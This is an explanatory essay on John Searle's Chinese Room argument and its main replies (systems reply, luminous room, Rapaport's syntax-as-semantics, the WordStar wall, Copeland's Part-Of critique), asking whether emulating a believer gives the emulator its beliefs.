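# Searle's Chinese Room and whether emulating a believer gives the emulator its beliefs

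## The thought experiment and the two questions it raises

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the Chinese Room thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The symbols the man hands out pass for a Chinese speaker's answers. Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself create understanding, in the man or in anything else. Hardly anyone disputes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but people disagree about whether the room as a whole, or some further mind that the man's work brings about, understands Chinese and believes what the answers express.

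The paper appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 27 commentaries and Searle's replies. According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument has probably been discussed more than any other philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed that test in 1950, suggesting that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for human in a typed conversation. Searle died in September 2025, aged 93.

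### The hamburger stories

By the late 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers claimed that their programs could understand English sentences. Searle used the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale as his example because he knew it better than similar work. Their program was meant to simulate the human ability to understand stories, which lets people answer questions about things a story leaves out.

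In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger at a restaurant. It arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most readers will answer no, although the story doesn't mention eating. In a second version, he is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying his bill. Now the answer is yes, which readers again have to infer.

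Schank's machines could answer questions like these by using a "script", a stored representation of what people commonly know about restaurants, for instance that customers who like their food usually eat it and then pay. Given a story and a question, the machine printed the answer one would expect from a person. *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies the program as the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, which Schank wrote with Robert Abelson.

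Enthusiasts concluded from such performances that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. Searle rejected both claims, though he added in a note that he was not attributing either to Schank himself. He held that his argument did not depend on the details of SAM and would also work against ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, or any other computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

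### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked according to that theory. Here, he imagines himself in the computer's place. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside lock him in a room and give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those of the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols to the first two batches and tell him which symbols to hand back. He understands the rules as well as any English speaker would. They let him identify the Chinese symbols by shape alone, which is all he means by calling the symbols "formal".

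Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the symbols he returns the answers, and the English rules the program. If the story is about the burnt hamburger and one of the questions is whether the customer ate it, the man compares shapes, looks up rules and copies out marks that mean "No, he did not". After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody who sees only his answers can tell them from a native speaker's.

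In Searle's 1980 version, though not in a short summary he wrote in 1999, the people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, and the man answers those too. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he answers the English questions because he knows what the stories are about, and the Chinese ones by matching squiggles. The English stories work as a control because the man and the room are the same in both cases.

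The English stories also help separate understanding from belief. Suppose one of them also tells the burnt-hamburger story. The man then believes that the customer did not eat, and he hands out Chinese symbols that mean the same thing. But he got the belief from the English page, not from working with the symbols. The question is whether running the program gives him the belief, not whether he holds it for some other reason.

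Answers about hamburgers are true or false whoever gives them. In Searle's 1990 version for Scientific American, the people outside instead ask, in Chinese, for the man's favourite colour, and the rules lead him to return symbols that mean "My favorite is blue, but I also like green a lot." The man may prefer red, but he is not lying, because he does not know that anyone asked him anything. For the answer to be true, though, "my" has to refer to someone, and if it does not refer to the man, it is unclear whom it refers to.

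### Turing's paper machine

The idea of a person carrying out a program is older than Searle's room. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a "paper machine", a series of simple steps like a computer program, but written in ordinary language for a person to follow. He wrote one that played chess. No computer of the time could run it, so he worked through it himself with pencil and paper, taking more than half an hour over each move. He lost a game this way to a colleague, Alick Glennie.

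Although Turing knew how to play chess, his operator doesn't need to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical person who has never heard of chess, alone in a closed room with an instruction book. The person follows the book to write strings such as "N-KB3" on slips of paper and pushes them under the door. The people outside recognise the strings as chess notation, move the pieces, and push their own moves back. If they look only at the board, they may well decide that somebody in the room plays very well. Searle later told much the same story in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He described a "Chess Room" whose occupant wins games by looking up meaningless symbols in a rulebook and understands nothing of chess.

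An operator who does know the game has to write down the program's move even when he thinks it is a blunder, so the program's moves may go against his own beliefs about the position. A person can therefore carry out reasoning he doesn't share, either because he doesn't understand it or because he understands every step and disagrees.

### Some terms

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. For example, the reader of the first story believes that the customer left without eating. Understanding here means knowing what words or other symbols mean, and it comes in degrees. Searle reported that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument relies only on the clear cases, English and Chinese.

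Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about hamburgers. Despite the name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Searle counted beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not undirected anxiety, which isn't about anything. His argument concerns intentionality in general, so if it works, it applies to the man's beliefs as much as to his understanding of Chinese.

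Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. On this view, SAM would really know what happened to the hamburger. Weak AI is the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for example by testing a hypothesis about how people use their knowledge of restaurants. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

Functionalism is the view that something is a particular mental state because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to door stops, since anything that does the job is one, whether it is wood or iron. A functionalist can therefore allow that an alien with no neurons might feel pain. This reasoning can easily be extended, though it need not be, to allow that a computer with the right program might have beliefs.

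Searle used the term "simulation", which is broader than "emulation". A simulation is any model that reproduces chosen features of a process, such as a weather model, whether or not it reproduces the inner steps. Emulation means running another process step by step, at some stated level of detail, so that its states and outputs recur. A laptop that runs an old console game by reproducing the console's processor instruction by instruction is emulating the console. A remake that only looks the same on the screen is a simulation of the original. The emulator is whoever or whatever carries out the steps, which in the Chinese Room is the man, or operator. The emulated believer is the mind, real or supposed, whose reasoning the steps reproduce.

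The operator emulates the program in his rulebook exactly, since he performs every step of it. Whether he also emulates a Chinese speaker depends on the level of detail at which the program reproduces what goes on in one. A program like SAM could match a person's answers about restaurants while reproducing little of what goes on in that person, and then we would only be assuming that a believer is being emulated. A program that tracked a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron would much more plausibly be emulating someone.

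### Two questions

The room raises two questions that people often treat as one. Does the emulator acquire the understanding and beliefs of the believer it emulates? If not, does anything else have them?

The chess player who has never heard of chess does not know the game in any ordinary sense, since he could not name a single piece, so the answer to the first question is no. The second question has several possible answers. The whole system of person, instruction book and paper may know how to play, or running the program may produce a player distinct from all three. Another candidate is the author of the rulebook, who does know chess. Searle leaned this way about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in The New York Review of Books, where he remarked that Garry Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. But the author may be asleep during the game and may never have seen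 the position on the board, so if anything believes that the white queen is in danger, it is not the author. The remaining possibility is that nothing believes it, and the good moves come out without anyone knowing that they are good.

The operator's ignorance is compatible with every one of these answers. Getting from "the operator does not know chess" to "nothing here knows chess" requires a further premise, something like "if the operator does not know chess, then neither does anything made up of him and his materials, nor anything his work produces". Searle's argument in the chess case was narrower. He argued that if the man does not understand chess by running the program, no other computer does so on that basis alone. This extends the claim from one emulator to others, so it still answers the first question. For the Chinese Room, Searle offered a broader premise. Suppose the man memorises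 the rules and does all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system lies outside him. Searle held that if the man does not understand, the system cannot either, because "the system is just a part of him". If true, that premise would justify concluding that nothing there understands, and much of the later argument is about whether it is true.

The unaided inference fails in at least one case. The philosopher David Cole (1984), in an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does, but that none understands English. Cole argued that the neurons would find it implausible that their collective activity could produce something that does, and they would be mistaken, because it produces Cole's own understanding of English. Searle could accept this, since he too held that brains produce understanding.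 He denied that a man with a rulebook resembles a brain in the relevant way, and Cole's example doesn't refute him on that point. But it does undermine any attempt to settle the second question merely by pointing to the man.

The two questions are also separate in the other direction. Even if the room as a whole knows chess, or some mind distinct from the operator believes the white queen is in danger, the operator is no better informed than before. He still cannot tell a bishop from a rook, and he will copy out the winning move without knowing that it wins.

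## Searle's view: running a program creates no understanding in anyone

Searle held that nothing in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, so nothing there believes that the customer left without eating. He argued for this directly from the thought experiment, and from 1984 he also gave a more general argument about symbols and meaning. Both arguments concern the program by itself. He thought that some machines, including humans, can think.

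### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from the thought experiment in three steps, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. I could run that program and get no understanding of Chinese from it.
3. So strong AI is false.

The "I" is Searle as operator. Step 1 is about everything that runs the program, so a single exception refutes it. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, explicitly took strong AI to make a claim this broad. He described its supporters as holding that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because thinking is nothing more than running the right program. That would have to be true whether the computer was built from beer cans or silicon chips.

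Some of Searle's critics, including the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt, defend a weaker thesis. In a 2002 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia, they conceded that Searle had refuted the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands, but defended the thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. The Chinese Room doesn't rule this out, because one operator's failure to gain understanding from a program doesn't show that every programmed computer lacks it.

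Whether the three-step argument is valid depends on what "whatever runs it" means. If it means whatever carries out the program's instructions, it includes the man, and the conclusion follows. But a supporter of strong AI may credit the understanding to the man, rules and records together. Step 1 is then about the whole and step 2 about one of its parts, and the argument needs another premise to connect them. The argument has the same gap if the supporter claims only that running the program creates an understanding mind, without saying that this mind is whatever runs the program. Schank's writing was unclear about what does the understanding. A paper he published in 1978 credited a computer in its title and the program, SAM, in its text. Searle meant the case of the memorised rulebook to close the gap.

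A few critics reject step 2 instead. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1991 that the man isn't running the program, because a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes what follows, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met, since it implies that the man fails to carry out the steps because he sets out to do so. Fodor's condition would also exclude the clerks, or human "computers," for whom Turing wrote programs during the Second World War, yet they seem to have been running those programs.

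The philosopher Larry Hauser accepted that the man seems to himself to understand no Chinese, but argued that he might understand it without being aware of it, since people can be wrong about their own minds. This is possible in principle, but the man lacks more than a feeling of understanding. If someone showed him the Chinese word for hamburger beside a hamburger and a shoe, he would not know which one it named. We would normally count that as not knowing the word.

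Searle was more cautious about the other half of strong AI, the claim that programs explain how people understand stories. He admitted that he had not shown it to be false, but argued that nobody had given a reason to believe it. He has the entire program for the Chinese stories and still understands none of them. He understands the English stories fully, and nothing suggests that a program is involved.

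### The argument from axioms

The more general argument doesn't mention a room. In the 1990 version, Searle called its premises axioms:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. Searle takes his example of a syntactic rule from Turing's early theory of computers, in which a machine might print a 0 on a tape and then move one square to the left. It can do this whether the 0 stands for a number, a restaurant or nothing. By contrast, when Searle thinks about the last presidential election, words may go through his mind, but they concern the election only because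 he attaches meanings to them.

In 1980 Searle had given a reason for keeping form and content apart. The belief that it is raining has a content, which the weather makes true or false. People can express that belief in any number of sentences in different languages, so no particular string of symbols is the belief. Formal logic separates form and content even more sharply. A logician can choose symbols, and rules for deriving strings from other strings, before giving the symbols a meaning. The logician then needs a further proof to show that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods.

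Nearly all the dispute is about the third axiom. Searle thought it was, at one level, true by definition, and *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, calls it a "simple logical truth". The axiom contains two claims, that syntax is not the same thing as semantics and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The first may well be true by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. By comparison, "boiling" does not mean "being at 100 degrees", yet heating water to 100 degrees at sea level is enough to boil it. Searle needs the Chinese Room to support the second claim, and the room shows only that the person handling the symbols gets no meanings from them.

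The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even simple addition. Strong AI, however, is about running programs. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because following a recipe changes real ingredients, which the text alone can't do.

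Searle had already replied in his 1980 paper that a program's formal properties have no causal power except to produce the next stage of the program when a machine runs it. Any other powers belong to the machine, and a different machine could run the same program without them. The parody is open to this reply because a recipe names its ingredients. Using gravel instead of flour would not produce a crumbly cake, and Searle could say that brain chemistry matters to understanding as flour matters to the cake. Still, a running program does impose a definite causal order on a physical machine. We cannot tell from the definition of syntax alone whether that order could be enough for understanding, whatever the machine is made of.

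### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of Scientific American. In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), they agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but argued that Searle wasn't entitled to his third axiom, that syntax can never be sufficient for semantics. Classical AI research rested on the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the same cognitive states that people have. By adopting the axiom, Searle assumed that this hypothesis is false, which is what his argument was supposed to prove.

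They built a parallel case from the history of physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. A critic at the time might have argued as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

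To support the third step, the critic describes a man in a room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, he sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to be luminous, but anyone can see that it is pitch-black.

The critic's conclusion is false. The room looks dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the waves are much too long and weak for human eyes. Maxwell could truthfully have insisted that the room is full of light too feeble to see, but the Churchlands imagined his audience hooting at him. All he could usefully have done was to recommend more research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. The Churchlands thought defenders of classical AI should answer Searle in the same way, though they didn't expect classical AI to succeed. They thought it used the wrong kind of machine and put more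 hope in networks modelled on the brain.

Searle objected to comparisons of this kind because electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon with causal powers that physicists can discover, while the 0s and 1s of a program are not. Anything can serve as a 0, so 0s share no physical property and have no hidden causal power for research to uncover. He also thought that brainlike networks made no difference. A machine that works one step at a time can compute any function that a parallel machine can, so he thought a single operator could stand in for both.

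This is a good answer to anyone who credits bare symbols with undiscovered powers. It is less effective against the view that the whole physical process organised by the program is what understands, because that process does have causal powers, and in 1990 people knew far less about how such processes relate to understanding than they now know about light. The operator is also a fairly good authority on whether he himself understands Chinese, whereas the man with the magnet is looking for light that his eyes can't detect. But the operator is no better placed than that man when it comes to judging whether anything else in the room understands Chinese.

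The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle slowed the computation down until people would no longer call it understanding, much as a slowly moving magnet produces waves that nobody would call light. But slowness may only make understanding harder to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

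### Rapaport's claim that syntax is enough

Searle once asked whether anyone was willing to say outright that formal symbols are the same thing as meanings. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, was willing to say so, and he restated his case in "Semantics as Syntax" in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2017).

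Rapaport defines syntax as the study of the properties of a system's marks and the relations among them. Semantics relates the marks of one system to the things they mean in another. Although syntax looks insufficient for semantics on these definitions, we can combine the two systems into one larger system. The links between the marks and their meanings are then relations within a single system, which makes them syntax by Rapaport's definition. The semantics of the smaller system is therefore part of the syntax of the larger one.

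Rapaport lets readers experience the difference that meanings make. He introduces marks such as A1, A2, F0 and F3, and rules for producing some strings of marks from others. One rule allows a person who has F3(A, B) and A to produce B. Readers can follow the rules without knowing what they are doing, and Rapaport remarks that they may be starting to feel like Searle in the room. He then explains that F0 means "not" and F3 means "if ... then". The system is ordinary propositional logic in an odd notation, and the rule for F3 allows a person to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A".

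The reader now understands the marks, but only through another set of symbols that was already familiar. That set might need explaining through another, and the explanations have to stop somewhere. Rapaport holds that they stop with a system we understand without translating it into anything else, just because we are used to working with it, and so all understanding ultimately rests on syntactic understanding.

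Rapaport applies this to the hamburger. In his account, the firing of some neurons represents the word "hamburger", and the firing of others represents hamburgers that the person has seen or smelled. Both are patterns in the same neural system, so for the mind, the link between word and thing is a relation inside that system. He argues that a computer could have the same arrangement if it received input from the world and stored it alongside its words.

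Searle replies that adding a camera just gives the computer more symbols. The operator could receive pages of numbers that, unknown to him, come from a camera pointed at a hamburger, and the rulebook could tell him to file them next to a certain Chinese character. He would still not learn that the character means "hamburger", or that hamburgers have anything to do with his work.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "syntax". Rapaport uses it so broadly that any set of objects with properties and relations has a syntax, including the world itself. Even the relation between a word and a real hamburger outside the room is syntactic in that sense. Searle's axiom doesn't rule out that relation, because it concerned symbols that a person or machine identifies by shape alone. The substantive question is whether links between internal patterns can make one of the patterns about hamburgers.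 Rapaport thinks they do this in people, so they could do it in computers. Searle thinks people have something else, which their brains produce. Rapaport describes the dispute as a clash of fundamental intuitions, and his definitions don't resolve it.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle suspected that many people believed in strong AI because they confused simulating a process with duplicating it. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them or a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He added that nobody could run a car on a simulation of burning petrol, or digest a pizza by simulating a stomach on a computer. In his view, even a simulation of the brain that was accurate down to the last synapse could be only a model of what the brain does.

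But some simulations do produce the real thing. If a laptop emulates a pocket calculator and someone enters 17 × 23, the laptop displays 391, which is the actual product and as reliable as the original calculator's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds other doubtful cases. A person with artificial legs may really be walking, even though walking is normally done with biological limbs, and it is unclear whether an artificial heart simulates a heart or is one made from different materials.

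Chalmers proposed a principle for telling the cases apart. Some properties, which he calls organisational invariants, depend only on how the parts of a system are organised, meaning which states lead to which others. A simulation that reproduces the organisation will also have these properties. Calculating a product seems to be an organisational invariant, but being wet clearly is not, since it takes water.

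Searle would not have accepted calculation as an example of a simulation duplicating understanding. He allowed that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities", but he held that a computer that types "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add. In his view, people add, using the machines. A simulated calculator can display the same answer as a real one, but that doesn't show whether a simulation can also duplicate the belief that 17 × 23 is 391. The fact that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet doesn't settle this either. Someone who compares understanding to digestion has already assumed that understanding depends on particular materials.

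The philosopher Jack Copeland accused Searle of the opposite mistake, inferring that something lacks a property because a simulation of it lacks that property. Searle rightly insisted that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, so this inference fails. A computer that simulates a storm stays dry, but we can't conclude from this that the storm was dry. Copeland argued that Searle reasoned this way about brainlike networks, concluding that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the operator can simulate it without understanding Chinese.

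Searle's 1990 wording partly protects him from Copeland's objection. He wrote that if the man does not understand Chinese "solely by virtue of doing the computations", neither does the network. On this wording, the network might still understand Chinese for some other reason, such as its physical make-up. The objection therefore works against the claim that the network understands nothing, but not against the claim that computation alone doesn't give it understanding.

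### The wall that runs WordStar

In the 1990s Searle came to think that he had conceded too much. He had accepted as fact that computers run programs, and denied only that this gives them minds. Now he argued that nothing runs a program except relative to an observer. Voltages are physical, but a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. In his best-known example, he claimed that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules matches the formal structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If such a match is enough to run a program, the wall is running WordStar. He wrote in 1993 that the point was obvious and that he should have seen it ten years earlier.

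If Searle was right, the theory that the mind is a program is not even clear enough to be false. A reviewer of one of his books explained in The New York Review of Books that computers run programs only because people with minds can interpret what the machines do in that way. Saying that the brain runs a program therefore presupposes a mind that interprets the brain, so it can't explain what a mind is.

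The wall example also raises a more direct problem for strong AI. If a wall runs every program, it runs the program for Chinese, so strong AI implies that the wall understands Chinese. Supporters of strong AI therefore need to say what running a program requires beyond a matching pattern.

Chalmers answers that a program specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise, as well as what does happen. Suppose someone types "hamburger" in WordStar and the word appears on the screen. If they had typed "pizza", that word would have appeared instead, and if they had pressed the delete key, a letter would have vanished. These statements about what would have happened, called counterfactuals, are true because each state of the computer causes the next in a regular way. An observer might look back over a minute of molecular movement in the wall and pair each stage with a stage of one typing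 session. But the movement would not have changed to match if the typist had pressed another key, so the wall isn't running the program.

The philosophers Ned Block and John Haugeland made similar replies. Haugeland added that a symbol in a computer has to be something the system can reliably write and later read back, and that a pattern picked out of a wall's molecules doesn't meet this requirement.

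This answer deals with the wall example and makes a machine's causal organisation a matter of fact again. It doesn't show that the machine's symbols have a meaning of their own. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if we read high as 1 and low as 0, but "or" if we read high as 0 and low as 1. The counterfactuals about voltages are the same under both readings, so the choice between them is still ours unless something else about the circuit settles it.

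The narrow argument depends on the man running the program for Chinese, not on Searle's claim about walls. By Chalmers's standard the man does run it, since if he had received a different question, he would have followed different rules and handed out different symbols. One can therefore reject the claim about walls and still accept what Searle concluded from the room.

### Biological naturalism

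Searle's theory of the mind is called biological naturalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness also exists in those processes, as a feature of the brain. He thought of understanding the same way.

- Brains cause understanding, through specific biological processes. Searle compared this to thirst: a substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst.
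- Other materials might cause it too. Martians could have intentionality with brains made of different stuff, and whether they do is an empirical question, like the question whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.
- A program cannot cause it alone, whatever runs the program. An artificial brain would need causal powers equivalent to those by which real brains produce minds.

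Searle's requirement of equivalent powers allows for a thinking machine without neurons. He compared it to saying that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The electric engine can meet that requirement without pistons.

Critics object that Searle never said which causal powers matter. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle made intentionality sound like a substance the brain secretes. Pinker thought the relevant powers lay in the patterns of connection that let the brain process information, and a computer might reproduce those patterns. Searle called this way of thinking a form of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. He argued that if the same mind could run on neurons, water pipes or anything else, then what makes it a mind has no essential connection with the brain. Functionalists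 can accept this without believing in souls, since a doorstop also needs no particular material and is still a physical object.

Another difficulty is explaining why understanding evolved. Natural selection works through what animals do, and Searle allowed that a program could produce the same behaviour as a person without any understanding. If so, understanding would give creatures no advantage over those that merely process information. Searle could answer that evolution had to work with living cells, and that understanding may be how brains made of cells produce intelligent behaviour, even if some other mechanism could produce it without understanding.

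Searle wrote that machines can obviously think, because humans are machines. He thought a manufactured machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, since a brain has some level of description at which it is running a program. He denied only that something could think *solely* because it ran the right program. People often summarise his view as a denial that machines can think, but he rejected that summary. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia's overview describes his argument as an attempt to prove that digital computers can never understand language or think, though it later says correctly that he didn't claim that no machine can think.

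Searle said that Schank's computer understood nothing, not even partially. The Chinese Room shows at most that the program would not give the computer any understanding, so Searle also has to assume that nothing else about the computer would. In 1990, however, he wrote that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible, though nobody yet knew.

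## The systems reply: the whole system understands

The most common answer to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the man understands no Chinese but the whole system he is part of understands the stories. That system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the batches of symbols. Searle heard this reply when he presented his example to AI researchers. He labels it "Berkeley" in his paper, though some later accounts credit it to Yale, where Schank worked.

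The philosopher Georges Rey, in a 1986 version of the reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions. Nobody looks for knowledge of restaurants in the processor, which could run SAM one minute and a payroll program the next. Any knowledge the machine has of restaurants is in the stored script and the rules for using it.

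Suppose the operators work in shifts. The man receives the story of the burnt hamburger, makes the notes that the rules require and goes home before any questions arrive. A second English speaker, who has never seen the story, takes over. She follows the rules, consults his notes and hands out the marks that mean "No, he did not". That answer depends on what happened to the customer, which neither operator knows. Ray Kurzweil made a similar point in 2002 when he called the man just an implementer, of no significance. The change of shift gives us a reason to ask whether the system understands, as well as whether the man does. But a filing cabinet can hold information about a customer without believing any of it, so we could still decide that the system understands nothing.

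The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong kind of thing. She was discussing a variant in which the man sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. In her view, a person's brain makes it possible for the person to understand English, but the brain itself doesn't understand it. If so, we shouldn't expect the man to understand, even if the robot does. Boden also pointed out that the man, unlike a processor, is a conscious agent. Readers naturally imagine the scene from his position and so overlook the system as a whole.

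Ned Block, who was among the first to argue for the systems reply, divided it into two parts. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reproduces the passage. The negative part is that what is true of Bill need not be true of his company, which may have sold uranium to North Korea even if he has not. Similarly, Bill's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that a system containing him is ignorant of it. The positive part is that the system does understand Chinese. Someone can accept the negative part and still think that the room understands nothing.

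### The memorised rulebook

Searle first answered by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook, so that the whole system is inside him and he can work outdoors. The man still doesn't understand the stories, and Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

Searle was somewhat embarrassed to give even this much of an answer. He found it hard to see how adding bits of paper to a person who didn't understand Chinese could produce something that did, and he thought only someone in the grip of an ideology would find the idea plausible.

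The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this answer with a later argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory but can recall things by looking them up in a notebook. If a notebook outside the head can restore a mental ability, moving its contents into the head should preserve whatever ability the man and the notebook had together. The operator memorises everything and doesn't come to understand Chinese, so, by this reasoning, the operator and rulebook never understood it together.

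The comparison helps Searle less than it seems to. Otto uses a notebook entry because he can read it and knows what it says, whereas the operator can't read the Chinese records before or after he memorises them. Memorising them does let him produce the right answers without any paper. The question of whether anything understands those answers remains, but it is now about a process inside one man's head.

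### Subsystems and stomachs

Some defenders responded that the man who memorises the rulebook contains two largely unrelated subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle's second answer was that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and that it is answering questions. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is really just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules written in English.

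This accurately describes what the man knows. He learned from an English rulebook that one shape follows another, so that knowledge belongs to the English speaker. But the defender's claim was about the process the man carries out by following the rules, and Searle describes that process by listing what the man knows while he carries it out. If the process understands Chinese, we wouldn't expect that understanding to appear on the list.

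Searle's request for evidence was a stronger objection. As far as he could tell, the only reason to credit the man with a subsystem that understands Chinese was that he produces the right outputs by following a program, and so passes the Turing test. Searle's example was meant to show that two systems can both pass while only one understands. Kurzweil's version of the reply is open to this objection because he held that a system that displays the capacity to understand Chinese must really understand it, which assumes that the Turing test is a good test.

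Searle's third answer was that the systems reply implies that absurd things have minds. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, yet nobody wants to say it understands anything. If input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, he saw no principled way to exclude stomachs, hearts and livers. (The AI researcher John McCarthy was willing to say that even thermostats have beliefs.) A critic might object that the Chinese system takes in information while the stomach takes in food. Searle replied that from his own point of view neither the Chinese nor the food contains information, and that outsiders could treat what goes in and out of his digestive organs as information if they wanted to.

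A supporter of strong AI can answer that the stomach runs the wrong programs. Strong AI claimed that the right program produces understanding, and a stomach has no states that would make it answer differently about the burnt hamburger and the good one. An observer could invent a code that turns one afternoon's digestion into Chinese answers, but the code would fail as soon as somebody asked a different question, as would a similar code for the wall that supposedly runs WordStar. The stomach is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding, but less of a problem for anyone who can say which processing counts, though in 1980 nobody could say this in much detail.

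### The hidden premise

The answer about the memorised rulebook is the only one of the three that, if sound, would show that the system doesn't understand. Jack Copeland examined its logic in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* (1993). He began with the original room, where Searle moves from a claim about the man to a claim about the system. Copeland called this plainly invalid, and compared it to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. When the man memorises the rules, Searle's reasoning changes:

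1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is now part of the man.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

The argument is valid, but Searle never defended its third step, which Copeland named the "Part-Of" principle. The principle is false as a general rule, since a grown man can't fit into a shoebox but his hand can. Searle needs it to hold only for understanding and similar abilities, so Copeland looked for a counterexample involving such an ability.

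Copeland imagined that AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, without damaging anything. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future. The researchers type in formulas, and proofs appear on a screen in symbols the man can't understand. Part of him can prove theorems that he can't. In a book from the same year, as the computer scientist Robert Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the imprinted part of the brain solves tensor equations, which relate quantities with many components. Copeland later added that parts of our brains solve such equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve one on paper.

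Copeland thought Searle would undermine his own argument if he replied that the victim can prove the theorems because part of him does. The victim sincerely says that he can't do the proofs. If we may overrule him, we may also overrule the operator when he says that he understands no Chinese, and Searle's argument depends on believing the operator.

Searle's better reply is to deny that the brain tissue proves anything. On his view, it transforms symbols that mean nothing to it, and only the researchers at the screen take the result as a proof. The cricketer's brain likewise behaves as if it were solving equations. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that running a program is not enough for real proof or understanding. The Part-Of principle was supposed to help Searle establish that claim, so he can't use the claim to defend the principle.

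Restricting the principle to understanding would also be hard. Copeland imagined that the researchers somehow get the victim's liver to do everything a brain does, with its own inputs and outputs. The liver could then understand things that its owner doesn't. Searle had said he saw nothing odd in the statement that his brain understands English, so he couldn't object that only whole people understand.

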